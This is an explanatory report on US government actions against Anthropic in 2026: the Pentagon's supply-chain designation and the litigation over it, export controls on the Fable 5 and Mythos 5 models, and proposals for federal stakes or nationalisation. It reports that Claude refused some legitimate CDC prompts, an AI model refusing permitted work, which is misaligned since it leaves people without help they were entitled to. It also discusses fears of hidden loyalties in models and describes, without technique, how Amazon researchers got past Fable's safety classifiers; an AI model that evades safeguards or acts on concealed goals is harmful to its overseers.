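The Pentagon's most practical concern was relying on a supplier that might fail it during a war. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander facing a missile attack could reasonably find it alarming.

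During the lawsuit, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. Nobody disputed that the company lacked the access to do so, that a deployed model doesn't change by itself, or that an update means installing a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. At a hearing in July, government lawyers said that AI models were too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this concern in September, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the Pentagon considered authorised.

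This is a serious argument, because inspectors can't reliably find hidden loyalties in a model. A model can also refuse legitimate work without anyone intending it to. In 2025 Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Lin found no evidence that anyone had introduced those limits maliciously, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But any developer's model could have hidden tendencies, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It said the difference was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

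The restrictions could also reach far beyond the Pentagon's own contract, because weapons makers and software companies use Claude in products they sell to the military. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes the November interview in which Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield. He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If they couldn't use Claude for their work, he argued, Anthropic's terms were a risk to that supply chain.

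Michael's list goes beyond the two restrictions Anthropic insisted on during the negotiations. He may have meant the company's commercial terms, which are stricter than the Pentagon's and could bind a contractor that buys Claude on the open market. If so, the problem was real, because the Pentagon might not learn that a restriction affected a weapon until a contractor told it. The two sides could have solved this by extending the Pentagon's terms to its contractors.

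The broadest argument was about democracy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive. Officials were asking only for lawful uses, so Congress could still forbid anything it thought wrong. Luckey also objected on democratic grounds to letting a company interpret restrictions on weapons.

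### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Michael alleged in his memo that the company's leaders had questioned one operation. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

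Anthropic claimed that a seller may decline to provide a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong, leaving the buyer free to go elsewhere. It did not claim a right to supervise the military. The company had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and would not have known if the Pentagon had ignored them. The Pentagon would always have had physical control of the system, which weakens the comparison with a private army. But the lack of enforcement also weakens the case for the restrictions, since a promise that nobody can check protects the public only if officials choose to keep it.

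Anthropic also argued in its petition that the D.C. Circuit had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Most suppliers set some conditions on how customers use their products. If honest conditions count as manipulation, a defence secretary can threaten any of those suppliers with the same label.

The company had unusually varied support. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, those who filed briefs supporting it included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The retired officers' support matters because the government's case rests on military need, though their views don't show what serving commanders thought.

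Before Lin's first ruling, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a government contract. The company warned that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. But Lin had blocked the widest parts of the ban within a month, so that revenue doesn't show that the full ban would have done little harm.

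### Ending the contract instead

Dean Ball, a Republican who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the Pentagon could reasonably reject Anthropic's terms. In his essay "Clawed", he argued that the proportionate response was to end the contract and buy from someone else. He described the attempt to cut the company off from its other business as a "death rattle of the old republic" and as corporate murder, the phrase that gave Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'* its title. On TBPN, he said that threatening a company's existence over a contract dispute was "not how America should work", according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026).

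Ball's position would meet nearly all of the Pentagon's practical concerns. The Pentagon would no longer depend on Claude, Anthropic would have no veto, and elected officials would decide how the military used the replacement model. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used law instead.

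Ending Anthropic's own contract would still have left Claude in other companies' products. The Pentagon could have addressed this by barring contractors from using Claude in weapons and command systems while letting them use it for accounting or unrelated customers. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is much closer in legal effect to such a rule than to Hegseth's announcement on X. The designation differs from Ball's remedy mainly because it marks an American company as a security threat, came without a prior hearing and could spread to civilian agencies.

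Luckey's argument about democracy is also consistent with Ball's remedy because, as Wiblin noted, it can justify dropping a supplier without justifying punishing it. The poll Wiblin cited shows public support for usage restrictions, but it can't determine who has legal authority.

### Fear of a rival, or punishment of a critic?

Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The strongest evidence is the order of events. The restrictions had been in place for about two years while agencies praised Claude, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth announced the ban the day after Amodei's public refusal, before Michael had written the memo justifying it. That memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

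The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, though nobody can know for certain. Officials had demanded an end to the restrictions in autumn 2025, well before the public argument, which suggests that they objected to the terms themselves. This explains why they would drop Anthropic, but not why they told unrelated companies to stop doing business with it. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim, but its finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" manipulation concerns whether the evidence could justify the decision more than what Hegseth was thinking when he posted on X.

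Officials also kept trying to obtain Anthropic's models. Hegseth had suggested forcing the company to supply Claude, Michael continued to negotiate after the designation, and by April several agencies were preparing to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which was especially good at finding software flaws. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would behave this way, and she was probably right.

But this evidence counts less against Thompson's theory of why states confront developers. He predicted that a state would demand obedience from a company that claimed the final say over its technology. The government threatened Anthropic, kept using its product and stayed ready to sign if the company gave in, much as he expected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which is close to Thompson's description of the problem.

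These events fit much less well with Smith's theory that states will fear any company with a superweapon. The Pentagon wanted more access to Claude, signed with OpenAI within hours and put no limit on how powerful either company's models could become. As Wiblin argued, a government with that fear would have acted against the whole industry. Hegseth's January order did cover the whole industry, but it dealt only with contract terms.

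Others have since used the larger fear to defend the Pentagon. In November a think tank allied with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI, as Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The brief roughly follows Thompson's reasoning, but it came eight months after the designation, so it is weak evidence of why officials acted in February.

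The outcome doesn't fit Thompson's choice between submission and destruction either. By late November, Anthropic had neither dropped its two restrictions nor lost its business, and investors had valued it at almost $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The Pentagon had found other suppliers and kept its ban on Claude for defence work. Thompson could fairly answer that he was describing how a state would respond to AI far more powerful than Claude was in 2026.

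Meanwhile, officials had begun to treat the power of Anthropic's models as a different problem from its contract terms. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair security flaws, and said the whole government was dealing with it. A month later, the administration used export controls to restrict another Anthropic model because of its capabilities.

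## What happened when Washington restricted a released model?

Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws and combine several of them into a working attack. When Anthropic launched it in April 2026, it gave access only to 12 American technology and finance companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more American software companies later received access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how cooperation with the government then broke down. Officials approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security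 Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of that model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that could help a cyberattack.

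Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that they could bypass some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this and said that other developers' models worried him too. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance during a call about something else, but Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico report in which a source said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

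The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Dario Amodei argued in three calls that the officials had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

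Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them. The company's older models stayed available.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and both their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, presumably because the government could decide who used it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

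### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which retold Politico's story. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the order on the company's response to the government's concerns.

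Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in later tests, every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

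The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best evidence, because withdrawing Fable does little to protect anyone from an ability attackers can get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, after the order. It also acknowledges that the technique produced work Fable's safeguards should have blocked, though it calls that work routine and defensive. The company had said the underlying abilities were too dangerous to release without protection, so officials had reason to take any failure of that protection seriously. They learned of one on Thursday and could hardly have known by Friday what else the technique could get Fable to do.

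This may explain the hurry, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards by design, and only chosen partners could use it, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards gave officials little reason to restrict it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests another motive. A person familiar with the matter said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the NSA's earlier campaign, but the report relies on this one anonymous source. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue with it, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026).

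Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that when a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments. He cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Although CAISI reportedly praised the safeguards, the government's evaluation could still be right, because strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap. But without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell what the evaluation found.

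The two sides also disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. A White House official said the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Anthropic said it received a 90-minute deadline. A person close to the company said officials first contacted Amodei around noon, a little over five hours before the letter arrived, so both accounts could be true if the deadline came during those hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the government gave the company only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and by the time of its statement Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

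### Is using a model an export?

An export control requires a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main powers over civilian products with military uses, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. BIS can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

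If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States but covers other foreign staff, which is why Lutnick's letter could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

These rules make sense for a model's weights, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. But Fable's users never receive the weights. They send a prompt to Anthropic's servers, and the answer comes back over the internet. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

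| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain them | Most answers are harmless, and the letter didn't single out any kind |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

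Lutnick's letter covered all use of the models, the broadest restriction and the hardest to justify. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power.

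Commerce might argue that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can, with great effort, work out a program's source code from the "object code" that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. If sharing object code isn't a deemed export despite that possibility, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make every use of a model one either. The danger of distillation is real, but that is a better argument for changing the law than for reading the present law so broadly.

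The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. This rule was much harder to apply to a researcher from an allied country. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out that the order "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from doing research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. The other legal ground, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, isn't tied to those countries, but it still requires an export.

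Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, thought there was at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, unlike the one behind the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told *Fortune* that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a free speech problem, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce regularly sends "is informed" letters but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also said Commerce had not explained the threat or why it had singled out Anthropic.

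The episode ended without a court ruling on any of this. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### The voluntary system

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set out a different approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the NSA would use to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,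 and could choose those partners together with officials. Officials had 60 days to set this up, and seven weeks remained when they confronted Anthropic.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the order "explicitly barred mandatory government licensing", and that critics thought the export controls amounted to such licensing. But the order says only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. It doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. Lutnick probably didn't violate the order, but he undermined the message it was meant to send to developers.

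The lack of a framework may also help explain the confusion. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass would have to be before the government stepped in, even though Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before the launch and had said publicly that no safeguard could stop every bypass.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In exchange, Fable now interrupts more harmless programming work. The company also made four promises about its future dealings with the government:

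- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard for all leading developers.

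Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging bypasses. The scale rates each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. Officials using the same scale might still disagree about the other three measures.

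Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to work with officials on security for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic's cooperation is therefore voluntary only in a limited sense. The government can punish a broken promise by taking a major product off the market, but Anthropic can't be sure its models will stay available even if it keeps every promise, because "circumstances" is so vague. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it could reliably sort users by nationality, a similar order might no longer shut out Americans.

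### A different kind of dispute

The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's terms as a customer, and it could buy from another company. In June the government cited national security, and officials argued that people who bypassed Fable's safeguards would gain dangerous hacking abilities. Switching suppliers would not have protected the possible victims, so the government's reason in June was closer to an ordinary safety regulator's reason for recalling a product.

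Anthropic also accepts that governments should have this kind of power. Shortly before the directive, Amodei wrote that the state should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but he wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company said that any such power should be part of a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

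The directive did rely on a statute, and an outside company had supplied the warning. But the letter was confidential, gave no technical reasons and applied no published standard, so Anthropic's criticism of the process was largely justified. It is harder to decide what should happen during a fair process, since a dangerous model could do harm before the process ends. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately if they gave written reasons and an independent body reviewed the decision within days. Export control law let them act quickly without those safeguards.

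The episode fits Noah Smith's theory better than the Pentagon dispute did, because officials cited what the model could do, and Anthropic had already let the government test it. But Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with similar cyber abilities, and Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The earlier dispute may have affected how officials treated the company even if their security concerns were sincere.

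Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI said that it had shown its new models to officials and, at their request, would first release them only to a small group of partners. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. The government may have treated OpenAI more mildly because the two had better relations. The timing may also have helped, since OpenAI agreed before the models were public and so had nothing to withdraw.

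### Speed and discretion

Fable was unavailable everywhere about a day after Jassy's call with Bessent, and it did not return for another 18 days. The government needed neither a vote in Congress nor a judge's approval. The export controls ended before any court could rule on them, whereas a judge temporarily blocked the California version of the Pentagon's measures within a month.

The government could act this quickly because everyone used Fable through servers that Anthropic controlled or could have its cloud partners shut off. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A hosted model has something close to one, since its developer can switch it off. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) points out that open-weight models have no such switch. Washington therefore has the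 most control over companies that keep their models on their own servers.

As of June, the administration had formally used the power against only one company, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described it as a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers. The request to OpenAI showed how officials could get similar results without an order. Hoefer warns that separate enforcement decisions can gradually become a rule before anyone has debated it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Neither the directive nor the letters that ended it specified such criteria, so other developers couldn't tell from them what would get a model withdrawn.

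## How far could a government go in taking control?

The US government could go much further than it did in 2026. Its measures that year made Anthropic lose a customer and, for 18 days, a product, but the government never owned any of the company or chose who ran it.

| Degree of control | Who decides afterwards | Legal authority in the US | Tried with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | The company, except on what it sells to the state | Ordinary procurement law | Yes, in the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause |
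| Reporting and licensing | The company builds the model, but officials may demand information or block its release | Defense Production Act for reports, export law for foreign access, no general licensing law | Reports under Biden, export licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Security rules and staff vetting | The company, but officials decide who may work on what | Clearance rules for classified work, export rules for foreign staff | Only for some staff and models |
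| Part-ownership or a golden share (a share carrying a veto) | Depends on the votes or veto attached | Disputed | With the chip maker Intel, but only discussed for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Soft nationalisation | Officials on the most important questions, managers on the rest | A combination of the powers above | Only in part |
| Full nationalisation | Officials, or managers they appoint | Almost certainly needs a new law, and compensation | No |
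| A single state project | One public body for the whole field | Needs a new law | No |

The order is approximate, since a strict licence can constrain a company more than a small shareholding does.

### Licences and security rules

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No general American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, although the export controls on Fable had much the same effect for a few weeks.

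Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to go beyond licensing. In September 2026 he introduced a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until the department had set safety rules, TechRadar reports in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. A company that broke the law could forfeit its intellectual property and assets, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a column hostile to the bill. By early November the bill had not had a hearing.

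Anthropic is promoting a milder bill, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) unfairly describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't make harm below it legal, but his criticism raises the question of who should set the threshold.

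Security rules cover fewer people. A company that does classified work needs clearances for its premises and the staff involved, a requirement that Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted. The government has no general power to vet everyone who trains a commercial model. The export rules it used against Anthropic's foreign employees depend on nationality and don't test whether a person is trustworthy.

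Enough of these controls together would amount to soft nationalisation. The concessions Anthropic and OpenAI made after the Fable order gave officials more influence over releases, but the companies still chose their research, staff and prices.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

This Act does not allow the government to take over a company, though the Pentagon's threat to use it against Anthropic led some people to think it did. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same misunderstanding during the Covid pandemic. The original Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

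Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain:

- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- **Title III** lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of essential goods.
- **Title VII** contains definitions and several other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

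Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that could compel a developer. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This is an odd test for software, because a company can copy an existing model at almost no cost, though the computing power to run it may be scarce. Lawfare similarly points out that Congress designed these powers for steel mills and tank factories.

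The law firm Jones Walker distinguishes between ordering a company to sell its AI and ordering it to remove the safety controls it built in. Federal rules let a company reject a Title I order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer could argue that a model without those controls is a product it doesn't supply. The argument would have been weaker for Claude Gov. The two disputed restrictions were only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have said it wanted the same software on different terms.

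Presidents have interpreted the Act broadly. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Ackerman's *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, in Forever Wars, quotes former senator Phil Gramm calling it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, yet Trump invoked it on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. The bill would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, which would be a weak limit on a president willing to declare an emergency.

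### The steel mills in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and within eight weeks of the seizure the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that it was unlawful.

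Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government had told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the emergency.

Later courts have usually applied the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who seized a developer on his own authority would probably be in the weakest position, since Congress has let the requisition power lapse. A possible exception is a 1948 law that still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory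 military orders. No court has decided whether the law covers a company whose value lies mostly in software and researchers.

*Youngstown* protects companies from outright seizure better than from pressure. Truman claimed a power that no statute gave him, and he lost even though the country was at war. The officials who restricted Fable used an existing export law, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A president who wants control of a developer therefore has good reason to stretch several existing laws in ways courts might uphold, rather than seize the company outright.

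### Atomic energy in 1946

Congress can go much further than a president acting alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a whole technology under a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The government owned the fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act banned patents on atomic weapons and made a broad class of information about weapons and reactors secret, even if a private scientist discovered it independently. The FBI investigated people before they could see this information.

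Private organisations still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. A government that nationalised AI could likewise own the models and data centres and pay today's developers to operate them. The companies might keep their names and most of their staff, but officials would decide what they built.

The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology was hard to keep. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from stolen American secrets. In 1954, after eight years of total state control, Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence because it wanted them to develop nuclear electricity.

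A similar law for AI would cost much more, because the government would first have to buy the developers. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, usually the market price. At its first-day value of almost $2 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost about 38% of what the federal government collects in a year. The government could borrow the money, and the share price might fall once investors expected a takeover, but the purchase would still be enormous.

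### The proposals for federal stakes

Governments can also buy or demand part of a company to get a share of its profits, a say in its decisions, or both. Non-voting shares give them only a share of the profits, while a golden share lets them block certain decisions even if it is worth very little. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports growing interest in both ideas for AI companies. The US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025.

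Sanders made the largest proposal of 2026, and he wanted both money and control. In an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argued that developers had built their models from the books, conversations and other work of millions of people, usually without permission or payment. He concluded that the public should own part of the result. His bill followed on 18 June. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* sets out its main terms:

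- The largest AI companies would pay a one-off tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund.
- Seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
- Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them.
- The fund would start at about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

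The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But the companies may not have the cash. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay the dividend. The bill would also reach quite small companies, since it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic passed that level in 2024. Courts would have to decide whether a levy of half a company's stock was a tax or a taking that required compensation.

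Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports Sanders's aims of democratic control and shared wealth but rejects this way of pursuing them.

Trump had raised the idea of federal stakes on 5 June, before Sanders introduced his bill. Five days later, Trump said he would ask 12 or 15 AI executives about "giving back something to the public". On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a value of about $42.6 billion for that stake, based on OpenAI's valuation in March.

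Sam Altman's plan was for other companies to contribute too. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, calculate that 5% stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would together be worth about $800 billion. If the shares grew by 10% a year and the government sold a tenth of the original holding each year, it would receive about $1.4 trillion over a decade. They think this is far too little for a country whose national debt is on course to exceed $48 trillion by 2030, and they want a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

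None of these proposals had given the government a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by the autumn. When *TIME* asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he said only "I might", according to *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. In July, a source had told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, although earlier press reports had described preliminary talks with both companies.

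The administration had meanwhile bought stakes in many other businesses. In October, Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals worth around $30 billion. In the best known, the government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion but got no board seat. Days before announcing that deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* says the administration invested without congressional approval, which the 2008 bank rescues had. The Pentagon has cited the Defense Production Act and another industrial law as authority for its stakes, but the Act doesn't mention equity, and Lawfare finds no clear basis in either law. Companies that agree to such deals have little reason to challenge them, so courts may not settle soon whether the stakes are legal.

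Techdirt's Mike Masnick thinks the talk of public dividends disguises "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". His suspicion gets some support from the Intel deal and from the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI hoped to reduce political pressure. But OpenAI had already publicly proposed a public wealth fund, and the reports don't show that anyone threatened the company.

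A 5% stake without special rights wouldn't let officials run OpenAI, so Masnick goes too far when he calls this nationalisation. The greater danger is that the government would profit from decisions it makes as a regulator. If it had owned part of OpenAI in June, it would have stood to gain when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

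### The case for a government project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a government project, largely on security grounds. He didn't think a startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, or that a company's chief executive should make the decisions about such a weapon. He thought the armed forces and intelligence agencies had the experience and chain of command that companies lacked.

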